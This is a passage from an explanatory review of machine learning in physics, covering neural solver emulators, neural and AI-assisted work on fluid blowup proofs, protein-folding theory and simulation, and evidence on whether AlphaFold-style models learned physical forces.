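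The simplest trained network was the fastest on coarse grids, but PolyNet was faster on the finest grid. PolyNet ran at about the same speed as the ordinary GPU solver on every grid. Accuracy differed more than speed. All three networks had trained on waves of height 3 and were then tested on heights from 2 to 4. PolyNet matched the ordinary solvers at every height, while the trained networks put the waves in the wrong places, even at heights close to 3.

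In this equation a wave's speed is twice its height, so a wave of height 3 moves at 6 and one of height 4 at 8. A network trained on waves of a single height sees only one speed, so it cannot learn from them how speed depends on height. The late snapshots of the cooling rod had the same defect. Todorovic and colleagues therefore gave their networks a very hard task, and a network trained on many heights might well have done much better. The test supports the narrow conclusion that someone who knows the equation exactly and has a GPU may gain little by training a network to imitate it. It does not show that trained emulators cannot handle new waves, and it concerns orderly waves in one dimension rather than turbulence.

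### When an emulator beats its solver

Koehler and Thuerey proved that such an imitation can still become more accurate than the original, and the cooling rod was an example. With a moving fluid, part of the error is in speed, and the improvement has a visible limit.

Suppose a pattern drifts along a row of points at half a grid cell per step. The training solver is a common implicit one, so each new value depends on everything upstream. The emulator can use only a point's own old value and that of its upstream neighbour. Fitted to the solver's output for a single wave eight points long, it learns weights of 0.551 and 0.347. These are the errors after one step, measured against the exact motion, as a share of the wave's height:

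| Length of the wave | Training solver | Emulator |
|---|---|---|
| 16 points | 5% | 13% |
| 8 points (training) | 19% | 19% |
| 4 points | 52% | 39% |

On the training wave, the emulator reproduces the solver's error exactly. On the shorter wave, it is more accurate than the solver, mostly because it moves the wave at closer to the correct speed. The solver moves that wave only 41% of the correct distance, while the emulator moves it 72%. The solver's error at this wavelength comes from the way it mixes in distant upstream values, which the emulator cannot reproduce.

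The emulator is worse on the longer wave. Its two weights add up to only 0.898, so even a uniform pattern would lose about a tenth of its value at every step. Its limited form protected it from one of the solver's mistakes, but it still copied the solver's excess damping at the training length and applied it at every length.

Köhler proposes this kind of wave-by-wave analysis as a common way to describe solvers and emulators, because many network designs resemble classical numerical methods. It works well for two weights, but in a large nonlinear network the waves interact, so one cannot simply read the errors off a short table.

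### Neural networks and the search for singularities

PINNs are poor general solvers, but they have proved useful for studying whether a smooth flow can develop infinite speeds or infinitely sharp gradients in a finite time, a question for which ordinary solvers are badly suited. Mathematicians call this a *singularity* or blowup. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question for the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems.

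In 2014, Guo Luo and Thomas Hou found strong numerical evidence that the Euler equations (the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity) can form a singularity in a fluid inside a cylinder. Jiajie Chen and Hou later gave a computer-assisted proof. The cylinder's wall makes the singularity stable, so slightly different starting flows still reach it. Many researchers expected singularities without walls to be unstable. A simulation that moves forward in time is almost useless for finding an unstable singularity, because even the smallest rounding error grows and pushes the flow away from it.

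Wang, Bennani and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery of Unstable Singularities*, got around this by removing time from the problem. They looked for *self-similar* solutions, which keep their shape as they shrink and intensify. In coordinates that zoom in at the right rate, such a flow does not change, so they only had to find a fixed shape and one number, λ, that sets the rate. A network represents the shape, and training adjusts the network and λ to make the residual as small as possible.

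They built in known features of the solution, such as its symmetries and how it fades at large distances, and used a more precise training method than usual. They found three unstable solutions for flow through a porous material such as sand, and three for the Boussinesq equations, which in this setting closely match the Euler equations with a wall. The residuals were mostly between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻¹¹, whereas an earlier PINN had an error of about 10⁻³ on the Boussinesq problem. For a simpler one-dimensional equation, two solutions had residuals of about 10⁻¹³, which is close to the hardware's rounding error and small enough for use in a proof. In November 2025, *Resolving Sharp Gradients of Unstable Singularities to Machine Precision via Neural Networks* added a fourth unstable solution for the porous material.

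Wang and colleagues also noticed that in the Boussinesq case, the nth unstable solution has λ close to 1 + 1/(1.4187n + 1.0863). Nobody has derived this formula, but it gives a good first guess for λ when looking for the next solution. This is a small example of people finding a compact rule in the output of trained networks, though the rule describes the equations rather than the networks.

### The blowup proofs of 2026

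On 7 September 2026, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster released proofs, written with much help from AI, that the Euler equations and two related equations can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Tao (2026) explains the strategy, which comes from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*. One starts with a well-behaved flow and adds a much finer ripple, which makes the flow more extreme but needs almost no extra force. Repeating this with ever finer ripples makes the flow singular in the limit, while the total force stays smooth.

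A day later OpenAI announced a blowup for the Navier–Stokes equations themselves, also with a smooth force. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), 10,000 AI agents found the proof, and the programming language Lean, which checks every logical step, has verified it. The theorem in OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* applies to every positive viscosity. The fluid starts at rest and its kinetic energy stays bounded, but its highest speed becomes infinite.

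Any flow satisfies the equations if we can choose the force f freely, because we can set f to whatever the equations require. The hard part is keeping f smooth while the speed becomes infinite. OpenAI's flow is a shrinking vortex. Fluid spirals in towards an axis, spins faster as it gets closer, and escapes along the axis in both directions. When the time left before the singularity falls by a factor of a million, the radius of the core shrinks by a factor of a thousand and the speed of the fluid in it grows by slightly more than that. The core's energy still falls by a factor of several hundred, because the core contains so much less fluid.

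The momentum does not balance where this core meets the calmer fluid around it, and an outside force that made up the difference would itself become infinite. The proof instead adds rings of fine, oscillating pulses. Their velocities average to zero around each ring, but the products of the velocities do not, and these averaged products, known as a Reynolds stress, make up the difference. Engineers start with the average flow and guess the stress that unseen eddies exert on it, whereas in OpenAI's construction the eddies are designed to provide the stress that the flow needs.

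The remaining question was whether a fluid can blow up with no outside force. OpenAI proved in September that it can for the Euler equations. *Formalization of the Galerkin Construction for the Two-Dimensional Navier–Stokes Equations in Lean* (2026) lists a Lean version of that result beside the forced one. An independent group used a PINN to find a candidate blow-up for the same equations. Tao (2026) called the candidate promising but noted that its stability had not been rigorously proved and that doing so might take enormous effort.

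On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof of unforced blowup for the Navier–Stokes equations. With Matei Coiculescu, they also released a more readable proof for the Euler equations. Both proofs have Lean versions. Tao (2026) writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the Navier–Stokes proof begins with a numerical calculation. Alpöge and Buckmaster computed an approximate solution whose pattern repeats at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it.

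The square root of 2 is a simple example of how an approximation can help prove that an exact solution exists. The square of 1.4142 falls short of 2 by less than 0.00004, and between 1.4142 and 1.5 the square of x grows at least 2.8 times as fast as x. An exact root must therefore lie less than 0.000015 above 1.4142. For a fluid, the guess is an entire flow, and the residual measures how far it is from satisfying the equations. The mathematician has to show that the equations respond strongly enough to small corrections for some correction to remove the residual completely. A computer can help by calculating with intervals that are certain to contain the true numbers, so that rounding cannot invalidate the proof.

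A simulation alone could not have settled the matter. A vortex that keeps shrinking eventually becomes narrower than the smallest cell in the simulation's grid. Until then, rapid growth could mean a blowup, a flow that levels off a moment later, or a solver error. Each simulation also covers only one case, whereas OpenAI's theorem extends to every viscosity by a simple change of scale. However, the proofs don't help predict the drag on a car. They also don't show that real water can reach infinite speed, because the equations assume a continuous, incompressible fluid, and both assumptions fail before the speed becomes infinite.

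A checked proof can also be hard to understand. Two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Brumfiel (2026) reported in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* that mathematicians were learning little from the solution. Tao considers solving such problems only a proxy for the real aim, which is insight. Hansen (2026) adds in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written one. If so, the Lean proof still establishes the theorem it states, but it does not verify the written proof.

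People have begun to close this gap by hand. In *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, Lei and Ren (2026) took more than 170 pages to rewrite the part of OpenAI's argument that constructs the vortex and its surroundings. They claim no original mathematics but added a simpler linear model that makes the core of the vortex easier to understand.

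## Protein folding as a physics problem

Physicists know the laws that govern a protein's atoms as well as they know the laws of a moving fluid. But they cannot solve the equations exactly for thousands of atoms, and a protein takes at least a billion times longer to fold than its fastest bonds take to vibrate once. So they have relied on approximate forces, very long simulations and several competing short theories.

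A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules of about twenty kinds that share the same backbone but have different side groups. Biochemists call each amino acid in the chain a residue. Many chains fold into one particular shape, the *native structure*, and function only in that shape.

The "protein folding problem" covers three questions: what structure a sequence takes, how the chain gets there, and which forces decide the outcome. In *How Do Proteins Fold?*, Bustamante, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) consider the first largely solved by AlphaFold, a network trained on known structures and sequences, but the other two unsolved.

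### Anfinsen's experiment

Around 1960, the American biochemist Christian Anfinsen showed that a protein chain can fold into its structure without help. He worked with ribonuclease A, an enzyme of 124 residues with four sulphur bridges that link distant parts of the chain. He broke the bridges and unfolded the chain in concentrated urea. When he removed the urea and let the bridges form again, the enzyme recovered its shape and nearly all its activity.

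The eight sulphur-bearing residues can pair up in 7 × 5 × 3, or 105, ways, only one of which is correct. When Anfinsen let the bridges form while urea kept the chain unfolded, he got a scrambled product with about 1% of the normal activity, roughly what random pairing would give. The chain therefore has to fold for the correct pairs to form.

Anfinsen concluded that the native structure is the one with the lowest *free energy*, a quantity that combines a shape's energy with the number of ways the chain and the surrounding water can arrange themselves. This thermodynamic hypothesis turns structure prediction into a search for a minimum. The experiment does not quite prove the hypothesis, because a chain might instead settle reliably into a shape that is stable but not the most stable, as Levinthal (1968) pointed out in *Are There Pathways for Protein Folding?* Many proteins in cells also need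 other molecules, called chaperones, to fold efficiently.

### Levinthal's count

Cyrus Levinthal asked how long a protein would take to fold if it tried every possible shape. If each of a chain's 100 residues can take three positions, the chain has 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible shapes. Trying them all at 10¹³ a second would take about 5 × 10³⁴ seconds, which is more than 10²⁷ years. Most proteins fold within milliseconds to seconds.

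The count rules out blind search, in which a residue is no more likely to stay in its right position than in a wrong one. Even a small preference for the right position shortens the search enormously. Suppose the right position is lower in energy than each wrong one by 2kT, where kT is the typical energy of thermal motion. The right position is then e², or 7.4, times as likely as either wrong one, so each residue is right 79% of the time. The chance that all 100 are right at once is about 1 in 25 billion, and at the same trial rate the chain finds that shape in 2.5 milliseconds.

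Using a more careful model, Robert Zwanzig and colleagues found that a bias of about this size allows folding within seconds. But Englander and Mayne (2014), in *The nature of protein folding pathways*, think it unreasonable to expect such a bias from a single residue, which has little ability to select its proper partners from all the others. So the paradox is easy to resolve in principle, but researchers dispute where the bias comes from.

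### Simulating every atom

*Molecular dynamics* is mechanistic simulation applied to atoms. The program starts with a position and a velocity for every atom of the protein and the water around it. It also needs a *force field*, a formula that gives the energy of any arrangement of the atoms. A typical one has the form

E = Σ k(r − r₀)² + Σ c(θ − θ₀)² + twisting terms + Σ (A/d¹² − B/d⁶ + C q₁q₂/d)

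The first two sums treat bond lengths r and bond angles θ as springs with preferred values r₀ and θ₀. The twisting terms describe rotation about bonds, which is mostly how the chain changes shape. The last sum covers pairs of atoms a distance d apart. These atoms repel strongly when very close and attract weakly a little further out, and the sum also includes the electrical force between their charges q₁ and q₂. Researchers take the constants from experiments and from quantum calculations on small molecules.

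At each step, the program works out how the energy would change if each atom moved slightly, which gives the force on it. Dividing that force by the atom's mass gives its acceleration, which the program uses to update the atom's velocity and position.

Most programs can only take steps of one or two femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10⁻¹⁵ seconds), because longer steps make the simulation unstable, as with the cooling rod. If a bond between carbon and hydrogen is 0.05 ångström too long (an ångström is a tenth of a nanometre), a typical spring constant makes the hydrogen accelerate back by about 0.014 ångström per femtosecond, every femtosecond. In a one-femtosecond step it moves 0.007 ångström, which corrects part of the error. In a ten-femtosecond step, the same acceleration would carry it 0.7 ångström, far past the correct length, and the next force would push it back even harder. Simulating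 a millisecond therefore takes at least 500 billion steps.

### From one microsecond to eight milliseconds

Until 1998 the longest simulations of a protein in water covered a few nanoseconds. In *Pathways to a Protein Folding Intermediate Observed in a 1-Microsecond Simulation*, Duan and Kollman (1998) reached a microsecond by using 256 processors of a Cray supercomputer. They simulated the villin headpiece, a fragment of 36 residues with three short helices, starting from an unfolded chain surrounded by about 3,000 water molecules.

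In the first 60 nanoseconds, the chain's water-avoiding side groups moved inward and about 60% of its helical structure formed. Later the chain spent around 150 nanoseconds in a compact state that resembled the native one, though its backbone was still 5.7 ångströms off on average and the side groups were not in place. Duan and Kollman did not expect it to fold further, because they estimated that villin takes 10 to 100 microseconds to fold. They had run the full simulation only once, so they could not say how typical its route was.

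One way around the time limit is to run many short simulations. A protein stays unfolded most of the time until a chance fluctuation lets it fold quickly. If it folds on average once in 10 microseconds, then about two out of a thousand runs of 20 nanoseconds should show it folding. In *Simulation of Folding of a Small Alpha-helical Protein in Atomistic Detail*, Zagrovic, Snow and colleagues (2002) used thousands of ordinary PCs to simulate villin for a total of more than 300 microseconds, and obtained folded structures fairly close to the native one. Freddolino and Schulten later found that normal villin reliably folded in simulated water in about the time seen in experiments.

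D. E. Shaw Research, a private laboratory in New York, built a supercomputer called Anton specifically to run long single simulations. *How Fast-Folding Proteins Fold* (Lindorff-Larsen et al., 2011) used it to simulate twelve proteins of 10 to 80 residues. Each run covered between 100 microseconds and one millisecond of simulated time and kept the protein near its melting temperature, where it folds and unfolds repeatedly. The runs totaled about eight milliseconds and included more than 400 folding or unfolding events.

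For eight of the twelve proteins, the typical folded structure in simulation was within 2 ångströms of the experimental one. All twelve simulations used the same force field, and the program was not given the experimental structures. This is strong evidence that approximate physics can fold small proteins. However, the native structure of one of the original twelve was unstable in the simulation, so the team replaced that protein with a relative of the same shape. The three proteins with the largest errors were all three-helix bundles, which may reflect a remaining fault in the force field.

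Such faults matter because folding depends on a small difference between large energies. A typical native structure is only 5 to 10 kilocalories per mole more stable than the unfolded chain. In a protein of 100 residues, errors of 0.1 kilocalories per mole per residue, about a sixth of kT, could cancel that margin if they all had the same sign. As *Systematic Validation of Protein Force Fields against Experimental Data* notes, a force field that makes helices too stable may fold a helical protein correctly because of that error, so a fair test also includes a protein made of sheets, in which strands of the chain lie side by side.

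Simulations are also limited by the amount of computing they require. Bustamante and colleagues point out that researchers chose or even engineered their proteins to be small and fold very fast, so these proteins are not representative of those in nature. Klaus Schulten, a biophysicist interviewed for C&EN's *Anton Supercomputer Proves Its Mettle* (2012), estimated that only about 10% of folding problems suited Anton's runs, because nobody can change the conditions during a run.

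### Funnels and native contacts

RNA, a related chain molecule, has a fairly good compact theory of folding. Its bases pair by simple rules, the pairs form helices, and the helices pack together. Most of the energy comes from the helices, so one can work out the pairing first and the packing afterwards. In proteins, the stability of a helix or sheet depends strongly on its surroundings in the finished structure. Bustamante and colleagues give this as one reason nobody has found a similar folding code for proteins.

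The best-known theory of protein folding describes the problem in general terms, as a surface on which each point is a shape of the chain and the height is its free energy. For a random sequence, the surface would be rugged, with many unrelated low points. The theory holds that evolution has selected sequences for which shapes closer to the native one tend to have lower free energy, so the surface resembles a rough funnel. A chain can start anywhere on the rim and move down by many routes, though it may get stuck in a hollow on the way.

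Theorists tested such ideas on *lattice models*, which replace each residue with a bead on a grid. A program moves the beads at random, usually accepting moves that lower the energy and only sometimes those that raise it. In a model with 27 beads, Andrej Šali and colleagues found that the chain quickly collapsed into a loose ball, searched slowly for one of a set of transition states, then folded rapidly. Pande and Rokhsar (1998), in *Folding pathway of a lattice model for protein folding*, followed hundreds of folding events in another lattice model. The events differed in detail, but their statistics showed an orderly pathway with recognisable intermediates. So even when an average over many molecules shows a single pathway, individual molecules may have taken different steps.

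A bolder simplification, the *Gō model*, assigns a favourable energy only to *native contacts*, pairs of residues that touch in the finished structure. The modeller has to supply that structure, so the model cannot predict it, but it does make a testable claim about how folding proceeds.

*Native contacts determine protein folding mechanisms in atomistic simulations* (Best, Hummer and Eaton, 2013) tests the claim against the Anton runs, whose force field allows any contact to form. It reduces each moment of a run to one number, Q, the fraction of native contacts present, and measures how well Q identifies the moments when the protein is crossing between unfolded and folded. For motion of this kind, no measure can give more than a 50% chance that a protein at the critical value is crossing. Q reached about 45% for a variant of protein G and came close to the limit for the other proteins tested.

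Non-native contacts had almost no influence on the folding route. The exception was α3D, a designed protein, which fits the idea that evolution removed such interference from natural proteins. This is a clear case of finding an abstraction inside a detailed simulation, because one number can largely replace tens of thousands of coordinates in describing how a protein folds. The result covers only small, fast-folding proteins, and the motions it describes depend on the force field used in the Anton simulations.

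Another short theory predicts how long folding takes. It treats the half-folded chain as a solid lump inside a loose tangle and assumes that the obstacle to folding is the free energy of the boundary between them. Because the boundary is a surface, this energy grows as L^(2/3) for a chain of L residues. *Life in Phases* gives the folding time as 10 nanoseconds multiplied by between exp(0.5 L^(2/3)) and exp(1.5 L^(2/3)). For 100 residues, that is from half a millisecond to about 12 days. The range is very wide, but Levinthal's count was exponential in L itself, so the formula shows how folding can take far less time than his count implied. It does not give any protein's structure.

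### Foldons

Englander and Mayne defend a rival account, in which proteins fold in units of roughly 20 to 30 residues, called *foldons*. By Levinthal's count, 20 residues have only 3.5 billion possible shapes, which a blind search would cover in 0.35 milliseconds. Each foldon forms as a whole, and later foldons form against the partly built structure, which guides them. Many contacts acting together supply the bias that a single residue could not.

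The funnel picture is usually taken to predict many folding routes, whereas the foldon account predicts the same intermediates in the same order. Hydrogen exchange experiments can partly distinguish the two. Researchers first replace exchangeable hydrogen atoms along the unfolded chain with deuterium, which is heavier. They let folding start and, after a chosen delay, expose the protein for a few milliseconds to conditions in which ordinary hydrogen quickly replaces any accessible deuterium. Folded parts keep their deuterium, so they stay heavier. Researchers then cut up the protein and weigh the pieces to find which parts had folded by that time.

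In ribonuclease H, which has 155 residues, four units appeared in a fixed order, and more than 95% of the molecules followed it. Maltose-binding protein, with 370 residues, first collapsed into a disordered blob, which ought to have been an ideal start for many different routes. Yet nearly all the molecules went on to form the same intermediate, with a time constant of 7 seconds. (That one step lasts almost 900 times as long as all the Anton runs put together.)

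Englander and Mayne also argue that some apparent parallel routes were one route with an occasional error. Experiments on one large protein, α-Trp synthase, had suggested four parallel routes. When researchers changed certain proline residues, which can get stuck in the wrong orientation, the extra routes disappeared one at a time.

But a figure of 95% does not rule out other routes. If one route's barrier is just 3kT lower than another's, about 95% of the molecules take the lower one. Guinn, Jagannathan and Marqusee (2015), in *Single-molecule chemo-mechanical unfolding reveals multiple transition state barriers*, looked for other routes by pulling on single molecules of a small protein, src SH3, with laser traps while varying the concentration of urea. They found at least three ways for it to unfold. Without force, one of them dominated, so ordinary experiments had detected only that one.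 Pulling in a different direction or changing a single residue could change the share of molecules taking each route.

The Anton simulations fall between the two accounts. Lindorff-Larsen and colleagues sorted most proteins' folding events into two or three pathways, but in nine of the eleven proteins they compared, these pathways were variations on one route. The other two each had two distinct routes.

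Experiments have ruled out the extreme positions that all folding routes matter equally and that every protein has only one. They haven't settled how common a dominant route is, especially among large proteins, or whether the foldons seen in a few well-studied proteins occur in proteins generally. Englander and Mayne themselves suggest a compromise, in which each foldon forms through a disordered search but the foldons form in an ordered sequence.

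*Determinants of Protein Folding Pathways* (Pennacchietti, Di Felice and colleagues, 2026) reviews proteins with nearly identical sequences that fold into different structures. These proteins can follow different folding routes from the start, with no intermediate in common, so slight preferences in the unfolded chain may already determine the final structure. But in families of proteins with the same structure, the route is often similar even when the sequences differ greatly.

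### Rosetta

A program can find a protein's native structure without simulating how the protein folds. Rosetta, which David Baker's group at the University of Washington began developing in the 1990s, combines pieces of known structures with an energy function. For each short stretch of the new sequence, typically nine residues, it looks up stretches with similar sequences in proteins with experimentally solved structures. It then starts with an extended chain and repeatedly picks a stretch at random, bends it into the shape of one of these fragments and calculates the energy. It keeps the change if the energy falls and sometimes if it rises. After thousands of such moves it has one candidate structure, and it repeats the process thousands of times.

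Using fragments shrinks the search. If eleven stretches of nine residues each have 25 candidate shapes, there are 25¹¹, or about 2 × 10¹⁵, combinations, compared with Levinthal's 5 × 10⁴⁷ for a chain of about that length. Some terms in Rosetta's energy function describe physical effects, such as atoms colliding, while others come from statistics. If two kinds of residue lie close together in known structures twice as often as expected by chance, the program can treat that as an attraction of kT ln 2, or about 0.7 kT. Rosetta is therefore partly a simulation and partly a model learned from data, though people chose the form of every term.

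In 2005, Philip Bradley, Kira Misura and Baker reported predictions within 1.5 ångströms for some proteins of fewer than 85 residues. Rosetta usually failed on larger proteins, and they identified the search as the main bottleneck. In the cases they examined, the native structure generally had a lower energy than Rosetta's incorrect predictions, but the program never got near enough to find it. Fragments provide much information about the local shape of the chain but very little about which distant parts should meet. A sheet may join strands eighty residues apart, and Rosetta had to bring them together by chance.

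Molecular dynamics simulated the motion of atoms realistically, but it was too slow to fold most proteins, and small errors in the forces could favour the wrong structure. Gō models needed the native structure as an input. The folding funnel explained why a protein's search for its native structure could succeed, but it did not predict which structure that would be.

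## Protein structures predicted from data

The sequences of related proteins contain much of the information that Rosetta lacked about which distant parts of a chain come together when it folds. According to *Starting at Go*, it was becoming clear by around 2010 that physics alone would not predict structures to atomic accuracy, and researchers had begun to use these sequences instead.

### Co-evolution

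Suppose residue 20 of a protein has a positive charge and touches residue 85, which has a negative one. If a mutation makes residue 20 negative, the two repel and the protein becomes less stable. A second mutation that makes residue 85 positive restores the attraction. Organisms with opposite charges at these two positions tend to leave more descendants than those with the same charge at both. Biologists can line up the same protein from thousands of species in a *multiple sequence alignment*, a table with a row for each sequence and a column for each position. In this example, columns 20 and 85 vary together, a sign of *co-evolution*. Lee and Porter (2026) say in *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* that about 98% of evolutionarily coupled residues are close together in space.

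Simple correlations can mislead. If residue A touches B and B touches C, then A and C also vary together, even if they never touch. If each touching pair has a correlation of 0.6, A and C would have a correlation of 0.36, which could be higher than the correlation for a real but weaker contact. *Direct coupling analysis* avoids this by fitting one statistical model to all the columns at once. In its simplest form, it inverts the table of correlations. Here, the inverted table has a zero for A and C and nonzero entries for the two real contacts. *Statistical investigations of protein residue direct couplings* (Neuwald and Altschul, 2018) found that direct coupling scores match three-dimensional contacts with very high statistical significance in thirty protein superfamilies.

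This method contains no forces or energies, but people can read its results, because each number refers to a particular pair of residues.

### AlphaFold 2

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 uses a neural network to extract much more information from the same alignments. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes how it works. The program searches sequence databases for relatives of the target protein and aligns them. It can also use known structures of related proteins as templates. It then builds two tables of numbers, one describing each residue in each aligned sequence and the other describing each pair of residues in the target.

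A stack of 48 network blocks, called the *Evoformer*, updates both tables. Each block detects columns of the alignment that vary together and adds this information to the pair table. It then updates the entry for each pair of residues, i and j, using the entries that link i and j to each remaining residue k, because the distances among three residues constrain one another. If i and j are each within 5 ångströms of k, they cannot be more than 10 ångströms apart. The pair table also influences how the next block compares the sequences.

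A second network, the structure module, turns the tables into coordinates. It treats each residue as a separate rigid piece and ignores the bonds that join the pieces into a chain. All the pieces start at the same point with the same orientation, and the module moves and rotates them in several rounds. Because the chain doesn't hold the pieces together, the module can refine every part of the structure at the same time. The program then feeds the result back through the whole network, usually three times. It also estimates how accurate its prediction is for each residue.

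Jumper and colleagues trained the network on structures from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimental structures. They later added the network's own confident predictions for other sequences to the training data. AlphaFold 2 uses a conventional force field only at the end, to remove clashes and strained bonds, and this step did not improve its measured accuracy.

In 2020, AlphaFold 2 entered CASP14, a contest in which teams predict structures that experimenters have solved but not yet published. Its median error for the backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. Once the sequence alignment is ready, the network takes about a minute to predict the structure of a chain of 384 residues, which is nearly five times the length of the longest protein in the Anton simulations.

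Its accuracy falls substantially when the alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences, but improves little beyond 100. Jumper and colleagues suspect that the network needs the alignment to find roughly the right structure and relies on it much less when refining the details.

AlphaFold 2 learned to predict the structure most likely to appear in the archive. It can therefore give an accurate structure for a protein that folds only around a haem group (a small molecule containing iron), even though its input doesn't mention the haem. A simulation of the same chain without the haem should fail, because it would lack the forces that hold the structure together.

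### AlphaFold 3 and other current models

*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to complexes of proteins with DNA, RNA and small molecules. *Analysing protein complexes in plant science* explains that AlphaFold 3 replaces the Evoformer with a simpler network, the Pairformer, and processes the alignment in only four blocks. A diffusion model, the same kind of network as in GenCast, replaces the structure module, so repeated runs can give different structures. It generates positions for all atoms except hydrogen.

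Models that predict the structure of a protein together with its partners are called *co-folding models*. Other co-folding models in current use include Boltz-2, Chai-1, OpenFold 3 and Protenix. ESMFold predicts the structures of single proteins without an alignment, using a language model that learned to fill in hidden residues in millions of sequences.

Much of the interest in co-folding models comes from drug discovery, where researchers want to know how a small molecule, or *ligand*, sits in a protein. On one standard benchmark, AlphaFold 3 placed about 81% of ligands within 2 ångströms of the correct position, compared with 38% for the best earlier method. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) cite these figures in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, but doubt that such accuracy means a model has learned the forces involved.

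### Evidence for learned physics

*Match and Correct* (Khire, Manikandan and colleagues, 2026) describes two views of how AlphaFold 2 works. One is that it recognises which known fold a sequence belongs to and then makes fairly small corrections. The other is that it has learned something like an energy function, which could score any shape of the chain. The two views are compatible, since a network might recognise a fold and then refine it using learned energies.

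The main evidence that AlphaFold 2 learned an energy function comes from James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov, who found in 2022 that its confidence estimates accurately rank candidate structures by how close they are to the true one. *Protein Language Models and Structure Prediction* (2022) reports their conclusion that AlphaFold 2 has learned a highly accurate energy function and uses co-evolution to guide its search for a low-energy shape. But a good ranking does not require correct energies. A function that made every energy difference ten times too large would still rank the candidates perfectly, but it would be badly wrong about how often a protein takes each shape.

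Chang and Perez ran AlphaFold 2 without alignments or templates and followed the predicted structure through repeated passes of the network. Mehta (2026) reports in *Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes* that their intermediate structures appeared in an order consistent with folding experiments and earlier simulations. Khire and colleagues cite contrary evidence from Outeiral and colleagues, who found that the successive structures such predictors produce do not appear to simulate folding.

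Mehta tried a different approach, shrinking and slightly blurring the weights in AlphaFold 2's Evoformer. As he altered more blocks, the contacts in ubiquitin, a small and stable protein, broke in the order known from experiments. Random changes of the same size produced only broken fragments. The match with experiments is suggestive, but the order may just reflect how strongly the training data determine each contact. Mehta used unusually small alignments and makes no claim about folding rates or how often each shape occurs. The method also failed to produce the second fold of KaiB, a protein that switches between two.

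In *Two Stages of Folding*, Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) intervened more directly in ESMFold, Boltz-1 and OpenFold, an open version of AlphaFold 2. They took a model's internal numbers for a hairpin (two strands lying side by side, joined by a turn) and inserted them while the model was processing a protein that has two helices in that place. They also tried the reverse swap. When they swapped the numbers in every block, about 40% of roughly 10,000 trials produced the inserted shape. They then repeated the successful swaps one block at a time. Swapping the numbers for individual residues worked mainly in the first eight blocks, while swapping those for pairs of residues worked from about block 25.

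They also found a direction in the residue numbers that separates positive from negative residues. When they pushed two neighbouring helices towards opposite charges in the early blocks, all three networks sometimes predicted a hairpin instead. Pushing the two strands of a real hairpin towards the same charge moved them about 10 ångströms further apart. So the networks use charge, and in the direction physics predicts. But they may have learned this only as a statistical pattern, because opposite charges often face each other across the strands of real hairpins.

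Khire and colleagues looked for geometry in OpenFold by using a linear formula to predict the final distances between residues from the pair table at each of the network's 48 blocks. The formula explained 50% of the variation in distance at the start, 83% by block 18 and 93% at the end, with almost no gain between blocks 18 and 33. They also checked whether the distances could belong to real triangles. Violations fell in two stages and rose in between, although every block contains the triangle updates. They are cautious about what causes this pattern, because randomly shuffling errors among similar distances produced a partly similar one.

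*Structure, Not Sequence* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applied sparse autoencoders to ESMFold. Sparse autoencoders express a network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Liu and colleagues found that ESMFold's language model already supplies properties of single residues, such as whether a residue belongs to a functional site. The later blocks add information about which residues touch and how strands line up. People can therefore describe in broad terms what different parts of these networks do, but nobody has extracted an energy function or a force law from one.

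### Tests with disruptive changes

If a network has learned the forces between atoms, its prediction should change when those forces do. Masters and colleagues tested this on CDK2, an enzyme that binds the energy-carrying molecule ATP. They first replaced every residue in the binding site with glycine, which has almost no side group. This removed the positive charges that help hold the negatively charged ATP, yet AlphaFold 3, Boltz-1, Chai-1 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom still placed ATP in the same position. They then replaced the residues with phenylalanine, whose bulky rings should leave no room for ATP. The models still placed ATP in or near the original site, in several cases with overlapping atoms.

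The CDK2 complex was in the training data, so Masters and colleagues repeated the test on a complex that was not, the enzyme MEK1 with an inhibitor. AlphaFold 3, Boltz-1 and Chai-1 again left the ligand in nearly the same place, while RoseTTAFold All-Atom had misplaced it even before the changes. To see how common this behaviour is, they tested AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes, replacing the binding-site residues with glycine, phenylalanine or residues with dissimilar properties. With each type of replacement, more than half of the ligands that AlphaFold 3 had originally placed correctly stayed where they were.

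Lu and Huang (2026), in *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling*, point out that structure predictors often train only on complexes that exist, so their confidence scores assume that the partners bind. A model given ATP and a protein that no longer binds it still has to place the ATP somewhere. This may explain why the ligand stays near the site, but not why atoms overlap. The models did respond to some changes. When Masters and colleagues added methyl groups to a sugar, which weakened its bonds to the protein and made it bulkier, AlphaFold 3 gradually moved it out of its pocket.

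Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026), in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, made disruptive changes throughout 200 proteins, such as replacing small water-avoiding residues with large water-loving ones. With 40% of the residues changed, AlphaFold 3 still predicted the same overall fold for single-chain proteins on average. With 20% changed, its average confidence was still above the usual threshold for a reliable prediction. ESMFold's predictions changed much more as the share rose from 20% to 40%. A likely reason is that AlphaFold 3 uses alignments, and a search with a partly altered sequence may still find relatives of the original protein.

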